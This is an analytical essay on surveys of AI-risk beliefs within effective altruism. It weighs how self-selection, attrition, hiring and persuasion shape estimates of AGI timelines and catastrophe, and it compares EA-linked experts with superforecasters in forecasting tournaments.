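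The ceiling also depends on what counts as a short timeline. Five years from February 2026 is early 2031, slightly later than the cut-off used here, and at least 15 people named 2031 or earlier. The definition of AGI matters more. If AGI only had to do desk work, and every attendee would then have given a date two years earlier, as many as 29 of them could have had short timelines. The risk estimates would then set the ceiling instead of the timelines. No more than 15 people thought catastrophe more likely than not, so the ceiling would be about 25%. It could be slightly higher if some people who answered exactly 50% allowed for a chance that nobody builds AGI this century.

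Without this calculation, the risk estimates can't be read as a measure of belief in near-term doom. An attendee who expected AGI in 2030 and one who expected it in 2045 could both have put the risk by 2100 at 50%, but only the first could believe in short-timeline doom. Even that attendee might not expect disaster soon, because humanity could lose control gradually over the decades after AGI arrives.

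Multiplying the median estimates, a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 25% chance of catastrophe, gives about 6% as a rough figure for the middle of the group. Perhaps no attendee held exactly those two views, but 6% is much closer to Ingrid's 3% than to Tomás's 42%.

It is unclear whether leaders are more likely than ordinary members to believe in near-term AI catastrophe. The share who believe in it is at most 22% for the Summit, 15% for the Forum's timeline poll and about 35% for the EA Survey, but a lower upper limit does not mean fewer believers. The 35% comes from priority ratings, which measure this belief much less precisely than questions about AGI and catastrophe. The Summit's attendees seem to have shorter timelines than Forum users. They may also consider AI more dangerous, since the few Forum users who gave a p(doom) had a median of 15%.

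### The argument over the guest list

Several readers of the results objected to the sample. One, Jan, wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. Constellation is an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House is an Oxford building that has housed several EA organisations. Jan described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly because they share an outlook, tell them to read memos by prominent people with that outlook, poll them, and present the result as what the field's leaders think. Jan guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

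Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted that the guests leaned towards this outlook and thought that was fair for an event on existential risk. Rodriguez also agreed that some people had read the memos before answering, and that some of the most popular memos promoted one of the priorities that did well in the survey. But the organisers chose which memos to highlight only at the start, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Rodriguez thought many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but did not have complete data on this. Rodriguez concluded from the survey that leaders hold a wide range of views.

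Jan's point about the memos applies mainly to the questions on priorities. Reading the memos' warnings about people using AI to seize power might well persuade someone that the problem deserves more money, but is less likely to have moved anyone's forecast for AGI by several years. It could have raised some estimates of disempowerment, though, especially among attendees who count rule by a small group of humans as disempowerment for everyone else.

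Another commenter thought that Rodriguez had missed part of Jan's point, because other groups also care about existential risk and do not share the outlook Jan described. This commenter listed five:

- people close to MIRI
- the campaigners of Pause AI, who want AI development halted
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems interact with one another and with society
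- people around Anthropic

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups had "decent" representation. The commenter suggested checking, as a stricter test, whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky for MIRI and Dan Hendrycks for the academics. The commenter, who didn't know the guest list, expected the Summit to do moderately well. They also doubted that a meeting of this size could consist entirely of leaders, since each group has only a few people who shape its thinking.

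Among the missing groups, more respondents from MIRI and Pause AI would probably raise the risk estimates, while more academics might lower them and move the predicted AGI dates later. Another commenter, titotal, noted that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry mainly about harm from today's systems often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

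If Jan's 30% is right, we can infer little from the survey about the field as a whole. If the Summit's guests represent 30% of the field and 22% of them have short timelines, the share across the whole field could be anywhere from 7%, if nobody else has short timelines, to 77%, if everybody else does.

Jan's complaint is partly reassuring for a reader judging EA, though. If the Centre for Effective Altruism invited people who mostly share an EA outlook, the sample is less representative of AI safety but more representative of the people in EA who work on existential risk. It still leaves out leaders who run malaria charities or campaigns for farm animals, and including them would probably lower the share who expect an AI catastrophe soon.

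### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Specialists' estimates were already high and very widely spread five years earlier. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that 44 people, or about 38%, answered.

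Both questions were about the chance that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been. One was how likely this was to result from humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The other was how likely it was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent answered 2% to this second question and another answered 96%.

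The results were less gloomy than Bensinger had expected. In 2017 Bensinger had estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer above 10% to a question much like the survey's one about safety research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Bensinger attributed the difference partly to changes in the field since 2017 and partly to having been too confident. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's later survey made a similar error about their colleagues' timelines.

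Five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their mean answer of 80% to the question about AI systems raised the overall mean from about 35% to 40%. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people who received the survey and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were only slightly over-represented. Bensinger also warned that some respondents may have known that the person asking put a high probability on AI risk, and that this could have influenced their answers.

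Another survey from the same period shows how much results can depend on the sample and the wording. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, many at the same organisations, and 75 replied. Commenting on Bensinger's results, Clarke gave their median for an existential catastrophe due to AI as 10%, a third of Bensinger's figure. This is surprising because their definition was broader and included deliberate misuse of AI. Bensinger suggested that the answer options were partly responsible. Respondents chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

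| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Far less valuable future because AI systems did not do what their users wanted | None | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

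The two rows for 2020 show the effect of a deadline. When the same researchers considered only the next 50 years, their median fell by half and their mean by nearly half. A five-year limit would presumably have cut both figures much further. Timelines may well have been longer in 2020, so a deadline could have less effect today.

Respondents did not have much confidence in their own estimates. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence in their estimates of how a catastrophe might happen, on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die). The median rating was 2. Many of Bensinger's respondents said their probabilities were unstable or might change if they thought about the question for longer.

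The 2021 and 2026 questions are too different for the drop from 30% to 25% to show that specialists have become slightly more optimistic. The 2026 question covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, which should raise the answers, and it stopped at 2100, which should lower them. Bensinger's survey also counted futures in which people survive and stay in control but achieve far less than they could have, while the Summit's did not. Bensinger set no threshold for "drastically less", and readers disagreed in the comments about whether losing a tenth of the future's value would qualify. Bensinger's sample came from a list of organisations, and the Summit's from the guests at a single event.

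A safer, looser comparison is that in both 2021 and 2026, specialists disagreed enormously and the median respondent thought catastrophe less likely than not. The 2021 results don't show how many specialists then believed in short-timeline doom, because Bensinger did not ask when AGI would arrive. A respondent who answered 70% might have expected AGI in 2026 or in 2070.

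## Estimating what self-selection adds

Self-selection alone can fill a movement with people who believe in near-term AI catastrophe, even if the movement persuades no one. How much more common the belief becomes inside the movement than outside depends on a few ratios, and researchers have measured almost none of them.

### The odds calculation

Suppose that 10,000 people know enough about AI to have an opinion, and 1,000 of them (10%) believe in near-term AI catastrophe. If 10% of believers join a movement but only 1% of the others do, the movement has 100 believers and 90 non-believers, so believers make up about 53% of it. A researcher then surveys the movement, and half the believers answer but only a quarter of the rest. That gives 50 believers and 22 or 23 others, so the researcher reports that 69% of the movement believes in near-term catastrophe, even though nobody has changed their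 mind.

None of these figures comes from data, but the general rule holds for any figures:

odds in the sample = odds in the source population × ratio of joining rates × ratio of response rates

Odds here are the number of believers per non-believer. In the example they start at 1/9, and multiplying by 10 and then by 2 gives about 2.2, which means 69% are believers.

The table keeps 10% believers in the source population and varies the two ratios.

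| How much likelier believers are to join | Sample share if believers answer half as often | If they answer equally often | If they answer twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 times | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 times | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| 30 times | 63% | 77% | 87% |

Joining ratios of 3 and 30 are both plausible. The starting share is just as uncertain, because it depends on who counts as a possible member. If 2% of people outside the movement are believers, rather than 10%, ratios of 10 and 2 would make believers 29% of the sample.

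Selection can also act at points other than joining and answering. It can affect which arguments get written and spread, which members leave, who gets jobs and promotions, and who gets invited to the meetings where researchers survey leaders. Small advantages at each point multiply. If believers were 1.5 times as likely as others to get through each of six stages, they would be about 11 times as likely to get through all six, and a belief held by 10% of people outside would be held by 56% of the final sample. With an advantage of 1.2 at each stage, the final share would be 25%, and with an advantage of 2 it would be 88%.

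The calculation can also be run backwards to estimate how common the view is among similar people who never attended. Roughly 20% of the Summit's respondents thought catastrophe more likely than not. If the overall ratio were 3, about 8% of these non-attendees would think so, and if it were 10, about 2% would. The estimates don't show which of the two groups is right.

### Which arguments get written and spread

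Selection starts before anyone joins, with the arguments people come across. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, made this case in an EA Forum essay about distrusting very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. In Sempere's view, a small and intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that AGI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. A newcomer who weighs the available arguments fairly will find more for the danger than against it, regardless of which side is right.

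A Samotsvety colleague whom Sempere quotes compares this self-selection to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists far outnumber full-time anti-apologists, so an apologist can sincerely say that the FAQ answers all the common objections. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million is unlikely to spend years rebutting it. The colleague imagines neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists who lose interest for different reasons. Each might offer an objection on the spot that the other side can easily answer, but might have developed a much stronger one with several years to work on it.

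The colleague concedes that the imbalance doesn't show which side is right, since biologists also had many ready answers for creationists. Sempere puts the chance of doom at about 10%, which is at the top of MacAskill's range. A person can therefore take self-selection very seriously and still think AI risk deserves a lot of attention.

Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of specialists, suggested in reply to Sempere that critics may have made just as much effort in total, but of the shallower kind that goes into winning an argument at work or writing a newspaper column. Bensinger also thought the imbalance mattered less than it once did, because anyone can now read the main arguments and judge them directly. If one side works ten times as hard, that makes a big difference when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. According to another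 reply in the same discussion, every widespread claim has gone through some selection, and usually this only means spending a few more minutes searching for the other side.

Bensinger has a good answer to the fear that some decisive objection is still undiscovered, but it is less effective against the worry that people weigh the known arguments differently. Two people can know all the same arguments and arrive at 5% and 80% because they disagree about how much each one should count. If people who give the arguments for catastrophe little weight tend to leave the conversation, the remaining estimates will be too high even when every objection is known.

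Some selection may work in the other direction. A different Forum member pointed out that the most persuasive argument for short timelines would be an explanation of how to build a dangerous AI, which a responsible person would keep quiet. In that case the public arguments understate the danger. Outsiders cannot check whether such arguments exist, so it is hard to know how much to adjust for them. The same member warned against counting opinions as if they were independent, because when ten people agree, nine of them may have got the idea from the tenth.

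Some evidence suggests that the choice of arguments affects people with no stake in the matter. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran an informal survey of the American public about arguments for AI risk. Adding a counterargument to each one dramatically reversed its effect on readers. A reply to the counterargument might have reversed the effect again or only cancelled out the counterargument. Either way, people who have heard only one side of the debate can't easily tell how the other side would have affected them.

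A similar selection effect biases published forecasts toward earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so the others' forecasts go unrecorded. People who think AI is close also have more reason to talk about it, and publishers have more reason to print what they say. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, the statements gave somewhat earlier dates, by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. A reader who knows EA through its most quoted members can expect at least some of this bias.

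### Who joins

The best data on whether a field attracts people with short timelines come from AGI research rather than EA. In the early 2010s MIRI collected public predictions of human-level AI, and AI Impacts later sorted the predictors by occupation. For predictions made since 2000, *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for a small group who were neither researchers nor futurists.

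Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did, which allows a rough estimate of a real joining ratio. Half of AI researchers expect it sooner than the median, so the odds are 1 among AI researchers and 85 to 15, or about 5.7, among AGI researchers. If selection explained the whole difference, AI researchers who expected human-level AI early would have been nearly six times as likely as their colleagues to go into AGI research.

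The estimate is fragile because the collection had only 13 recent predictions from AGI researchers, so 85% means 11 people. One fewer would lower the ratio to 3.3, and one more would raise it to 12.

Selection may not explain the whole difference. Grace also considered that AGI researchers might see something others have yet to notice, or that they might be subject to the planning fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take. Each explanation predicts a slightly different pattern of dates, but all fitted the data about equally well. Grace still found it hard to imagine that selection played no part. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers as a probable upper limit on the bias. By contrast, computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar dates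 in a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though AI Impacts did not examine that survey in detail.

These predictions are old and concern only when AI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone has a strong reason to work on AI safety and to avoid helping build AGI, so self-selection may well make this belief more common among safety researchers and less common among AGI researchers. However, some people take jobs at AI companies because they are worried.

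The most useful evidence on EA itself comes from the supplementary survey of winter 2023–24. Respondents estimated how likely they would have been to get involved if EA had not done significant work on the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought it at least probable that they would have joined anyway, and about 32% thought they probably would not have. Respondents also tended to say that EA's principles had mattered more to them than its particular causes.

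Suppose the same proportions apply to people who came to EA with an interest in AI. If 32% of them would have stayed away from an EA that ignored AI, then the movement's work on AI multiplied their numbers by 1/0.68, or about 1.5. If only the 57% would have joined, the multiplier rises to about 1.75. Both figures are far below the tenfold ratio in the invented example.

But a movement can attract such people for reasons other than its causes. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that respondents who rated AI highly tended to reject the idea that EA should defer to mainstream experts. People who enjoy unusual arguments and don't mind disagreeing with experts might be drawn to EA's way of thinking first and to worries about AI later, or the other way round. Either way, believers would be over-represented, and a question about causes wouldn't detect it. The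 answers are also guesses about a hypothetical past, and they come only from people who joined and stayed long enough to respond.

### Who leaves

Departures change the odds that a member is a believer when believers and non-believers stay at different rates. If 80% of believers and 60% of non-believers are still members after five years, those odds rise by a third (80/60). For the odds to double, non-believers would have to be half as likely to stay as believers.

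Some members dislike the movement's attention to AI. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* covers a survey that 398 people answered in December 2023 and early January 2024. Of these, 304 wrote down reasons for being dissatisfied with EA. Among those 304, 22% named the way EA chooses its causes as a very important reason, and 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. The two groups largely overlap. The 16% is about 49 people, or 12% of all respondents.

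It is much less clear how many such people go on to leave. In the survey, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said they had become more engaged, but Rethink Priorities did not break this down by opinions about AI. In the 2019 EA Survey, 18% of respondents had lost some interest in the movement over the previous year. Of those, 12% said their preferred causes didn't match the community's, which was the second most common explanation after being too busy. They made up about 2% of all respondents. If 2% left every year for this reason, the total over a decade would be 18%, which is a modest effect.

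Data from 2024 suggest that unhappiness about causes doesn't easily lead people to plan to leave. Respondents who rated AI higher tended to be more satisfied with the community, while those who rated global poverty highest were less satisfied than those who rated it in the middle. But their estimates of how likely they were to be involved in three years hardly varied with their views on either cause. About 86% thought they would probably stay.

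All of these figures miss people who have already left EA. Rethink Priorities thinks very dissatisfied people may be less likely to take its surveys, though it also considers the opposite plausible, because some may be keen to complain. One reader noticed that more people gave satisfaction scores of 3 to 5 out of 10 in late 2023 than in late 2022, but no more gave the very lowest scores, and took this as a sign that the unhappiest members had dropped out. A commenter on the 2020 results said they knew many people who had lost interest, partly because they felt EA was replacing concrete benefits with speculation. If this is common, some of the link between engagement and longtermism comes from people leaving, and surveys of current members can't show how much.

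### Who gets hired, promoted and invited

A Forum member who has known people in AI safety for several years argues that careers strengthen the initial selection. According to the member, the field attracts people with a "superintelligence worldview", in which AGI is very likely to arrive soon and the main question is how it will take over. These people are the most motivated to work on the problem because they feel the most urgency. As they become senior, they set the research agenda, and grants go to projects that make sense within their worldview. Newcomers then absorb that worldview, and the process repeats. The member described the post as an unpolished draft based on impressions.

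Hiring could plausibly raise the share of EA staff who worry about AI, even if every employer fairly chooses the best candidate. An organisation that wants to prevent an AI takeover will prefer applicants who think a takeover is possible. If more EA jobs are in AI than in malaria, a survey of EA staff will therefore include more people who worry about AI.

Direct evidence would have to come from comparing applicants who were hired with those who weren't, using timelines and p(doom) recorded before the hiring decision. No EA organisation appears to have published such a comparison. The higher ratings that highly engaged members give AI may partly reflect whom EA organisations chose to employ, since working for one is a sign of high engagement.

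The Summit's results help show how uniform the outlook has become among people who passed through all of these stages, including selection for the guest list. Only about a fifth of respondents shared the worldview if it means expecting AGI within five years or so, but nearly three quarters did if it means expecting AGI within a decade. The Forum member allowed for either period. Respondents disagreed far more about danger. If hiring and grants do push people towards a single view, they have had more effect on beliefs about timelines than on beliefs about danger.

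Readers of the Forum post raised similar doubts. One had met many people at an AI safety conference who thought these dangers were only likely enough to deserve serious work, and who also worried about war, pandemics and inequality. The Forum member agreed and limited the claim to AI safety people within EA. Another reader, new to the field, had noticed that some people in EA think superintelligence will kill everyone, while others think AGI will be very disruptive whether or not it does. The member replied that the two groups share an overarching worldview because both treat AGI as unprecedented. This broader claim is easier to defend but much less relevant to belief in doom, since Ingrid would share the worldview and still put the chance of catastrophe at 3%.

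### Who answers

The ratio of response rates probably varies a lot with the type of survey. AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect less distortion in surveys than in voluntary statements. People usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and anonymity leaves people who want to promote an opinion with little reason to respond. These reasons apply fairly well to the EA Survey, which covers many subjects and advertises none of them, but poorly to a Forum poll with "AI timelines" in its title, which people click because the subject interests them.

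A survey can partly check for self-selection if it has a list of everyone invited. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, used such a list to compare response rates across groups and found that most were similar. EA has no such list, so nobody can say whether the response ratio for its surveys is nearer to 1 or to 2.

People who reach the same survey by different routes can hold noticeably different opinions. In the December 2023 survey, as Rethink Priorities had expected, people who had agreed to receive follow-up emails were more satisfied with EA than people who came from elsewhere, mainly the Forum. This difference concerned satisfaction, not AI.

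### Changes of mind after joining

Self-selection can't fully explain what members think, because many have changed their views since joining. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured on joining. Of those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and just over half now chose the long-term future, a category that included AI and other catastrophic risks, when they had to pick one broad cause.

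The published figures give a rough estimate of how far these changes shifted the whole group. About 41% of all respondents chose the long-term future, and 55% of those people had changed cause since joining. The other 45%, or 18% of the sample, had favoured it when they joined. Some others may have started with the long-term future and moved elsewhere, but they made up at most 13% of the sample, because 57% of everyone who changed cause had started with poverty and 11% with climate change. The share who favoured the long-term future on joining was therefore between 18% and 32%, compared with 41% at the time of the survey.

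Among people who stayed in EA, changes of mind multiplied the odds of supporting the long-term future by about 1.5 to 3. That is at least as large as the only part of joining that respondents could estimate, the multiplier of 1.5 to 1.75 for EA's work on a person's favourite cause. Persuasion therefore seems to be a serious alternative to selection as an explanation for cause priorities. The same may not be true of belief in near-term AI catastrophe, since respondents did not say when they expected AGI or how they expected it to turn out.

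The estimate also relies on memory, which can be poor even over a single year. Rethink Priorities matched some respondents across two surveys. Just after FTX collapsed in late 2022, these people rated their satisfaction with EA at 7.4 out of 10 on average. A year later, they remembered it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a slightly later, unhappier moment, but someone recalling which cause they preferred in 2013 could easily make a bigger mistake.

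Panel data avoid this problem because they follow the same people over time. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Over those two years, 36 of them raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven lowered it from that level, a net gain of 29 people, or 16% of the panel. Global poverty had a net loss of eight. Neither recruitment nor departures can explain the shift toward AI in this group.

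Changes in people's top cause were less one-sided, with 24 people promoting AI to first place and 13 demoting it. The panel also left out anyone who quit or ignored the second survey. Comparing members by when they joined is less reliable. In 2017 newcomers were keener on global poverty than veterans were, which could mean that people lose interest in the cause the longer they stay. But in 2015 newcomers were less keen on it than veterans, so the two groups may have arrived with different views.

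A larger panel that also tracked people who leave would show whether sceptics were leaving or changing their minds, which the usual surveys can't. For example, if 20 people in a group of 100 expect doom, and five years later the share is about a third, 40 sceptics may have left, leaving 20 believers among 60 people. Or nobody may have left and 13 people may have changed their minds, making 33 believers out of 100. A survey of current members would give the same result in both cases. The panel would need to record each person's timeline and p(doom) on arrival and again every year or two.

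Even a good panel would not show why people changed their views. They may have heard better arguments from other members or read the news. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Samotsvety forecast AGI considerably earlier in 2023 than in 2022. A year of rapid AI progress could explain that shift without any pressure from the movement.

Members also choose how much persuasion to expose themselves to. In the 2019 data, people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that advises people on doing good through their careers, were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future. LessWrong members were about 20 points more likely to do so. Both figures adjust for other characteristics that Rethink Priorities measured, but its model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices. The coaching may have changed people's minds, or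 people who already cared about the long-term future may have been more likely to apply.

Experiments avoid this difficulty by randomly assigning what people read. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that shorter timelines made readers slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly affected the policies they supported. One forecast from a stranger evidently has little effect, but reading it is very different from joining EA, where a person may hear about AI from friends and colleagues for years.

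That sort of exposure can change minds for bad reasons as well as good ones. Sempere observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk, and suspects that social pressure is partly why. Taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, whether true or false. Sempere quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. The co-founder later accused it of trying to lure participants into fearing AI. Bensinger, who had attended two of the workshops, found neither dishonest but thought the account described a realistic way for such workshops to go wrong. Bensinger also argued that social pressure is stronger outside EA, where the idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction and people feel free to laugh at it.

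### Whether selection counts against the belief

People who study volcanoes are far more likely than others to think volcanoes worth studying, but this isn't evidence that volcanoes are harmless. Similarly, informed people may join AI safety because the arguments are good. One would expect a high joining ratio if the danger were real and well-informed people could see it, but also if the movement simply attracted people who are easily alarmed.

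Self-selection does weaken the argument from agreement. If nearly everyone who examined the case for AI risk were convinced by it, that would be impressive only if they had not already leaned towards it. The fairest test would use people who study the arguments for some other reason, such as payment. In one such project, forecasters chosen for their scepticism spent a median of 80 hours on the question and still ended with very low estimates. This counts against the idea that anyone who looks closely will be persuaded. It doesn't show that the sceptics were right, because the organisers had selected them for their opinions too.

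Some people in EA already try to correct for selection in their own estimates. Replying to Sempere, an employee of 80,000 Hours put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 5%. The employee had reached a fairly high probability by taking seriously the arguments of people with high estimates, then lowered it because of worries about selection. Another commenter suspected that 5% has become a way of saying "can't rule it out". With so much uncertainty, the commenter would have expected some people to settle on one in a thousand or one in a million, but hardly anyone does.

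The 80,000 Hours employee also argued that if listeners routinely discount high estimates, people who want to be believed have a reason to state even higher ones. A commenter replied that this incentive could exist but did not seem to be having any effect. Olvera, who thinks many of the loudest voices in AI safety convey more certainty than they feel, would probably disagree.

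## Comparing insiders with outsiders

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and from what cause. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate change or existential risk in general. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

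Both figures count only extinction, and both are far below 50%, but they differ by a factor of eight. Many of the experts had some connection to EA and few of the superforecasters did, so the difference might come from EA rather than expertise.

### Four months of argument

The institute ran the exercise, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October. Participants first gave estimates alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next the organisers merged the teams. Finally, each team read what other teams had written and could update their forecasts again. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helped run the tournament, describes the process in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra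 Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. More distant questions, such as those about 2100, would be answered too late for this, so the organisers asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded good predictions. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded this way forecast near-term events about as well as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The headline figures come from a different question, which asked what participants themselves believed and carried no reward.

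"Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians were:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
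| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural events cause extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |

The first row is the most relevant to belief in near-term catastrophe. The median AI expert put extinction by 2030 at one in 5,000, and the median superforecaster put it at one in a million. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the same people might well give higher estimates today.

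Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, which have a long historical record, so a general habit of giving high answers doesn't explain the experts' figure for AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons too. Karger thinks this may reflect a belief about how fragile the world is, but accepts that a mixture of overly optimistic and overly pessimistic people would produce the same pattern. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk.

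The two groups were much closer on how fast AI would improve. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Experts thought an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050. They disagreed more about the consequences. Experts saw a 25% chance that annual growth in the world economy would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance. So in 2022, many people outside EA already expected very capable AI within a few decades but didn't conclude that it would kill everyone.

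*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in four months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's views. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. Another doubted that they had ever changed their mind in a comment thread. Karger, who followed the discussions as an administrator, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that accuracy on the short-range questions was unrelated to beliefs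 about existential risk, so later results haven't settled the dispute either.

### How much EA contact could explain

About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended an EA meetup, according to a sentence from the full report quoted by a commenter on the announcement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a "convenience sample", younger than one might expect and more associated with EA. The organisers wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, asked their own contacts to spread the word, and chose from about 500 applicants.

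The institute does not appear to have published forecasts split by EA contact, so the effect of contact can only be bounded by arithmetic. Suppose forecasts depended only on whether someone had attended a meetup, with attendees in both groups giving the same average answer and non-attendees giving another. The gap would be largest if non-attendees all answered zero. The AI experts' average would then be 4.7 times the superforecasters', because 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended. The experts' actual median was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. For attendance to produce a gap that large, about 71% of the experts would have to have attended.

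That is possible, because the 42% covers experts of every kind and the share among AI experts could be higher. The AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about 0.1% to near-certainty, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. If the 42% who had attended a meetup had given the highest 42% of answers, the median among the others would be about 0.7%. That is still nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, and the assumption is far too generous because it requires every attendee to be more worried than every non-attendee.

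Contact with EA could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. It may also explain very little, because one meetup may not have influenced the people who went, and people already worried about AI have a good reason to go.

Other kinds of selection complicate the comparison. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers and preferred to do crosswords or read books. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap is wider than the one in the table.

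A commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who agreed to take part may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. Superforecasters routinely enter forecasting tournaments, but doing so is unusual for a busy expert. The commenter proposed a fair test of this explanation, which was to recruit academics from unrelated fields and see whether those who volunteered also gave high estimates.

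### Eleven against eleven

Some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk, and others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. To see whether closer contact would reduce the disagreement, the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI risk.

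The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. For the concerned group, the researchers looked for people they expected to answer above 10%, first through recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff and then more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists, including people at Rethink Priorities. The concerned group is therefore a fairly good stand-in for well-informed EA insiders, although the researchers chose its members for being worried.

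The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. It didn't cover a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
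| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

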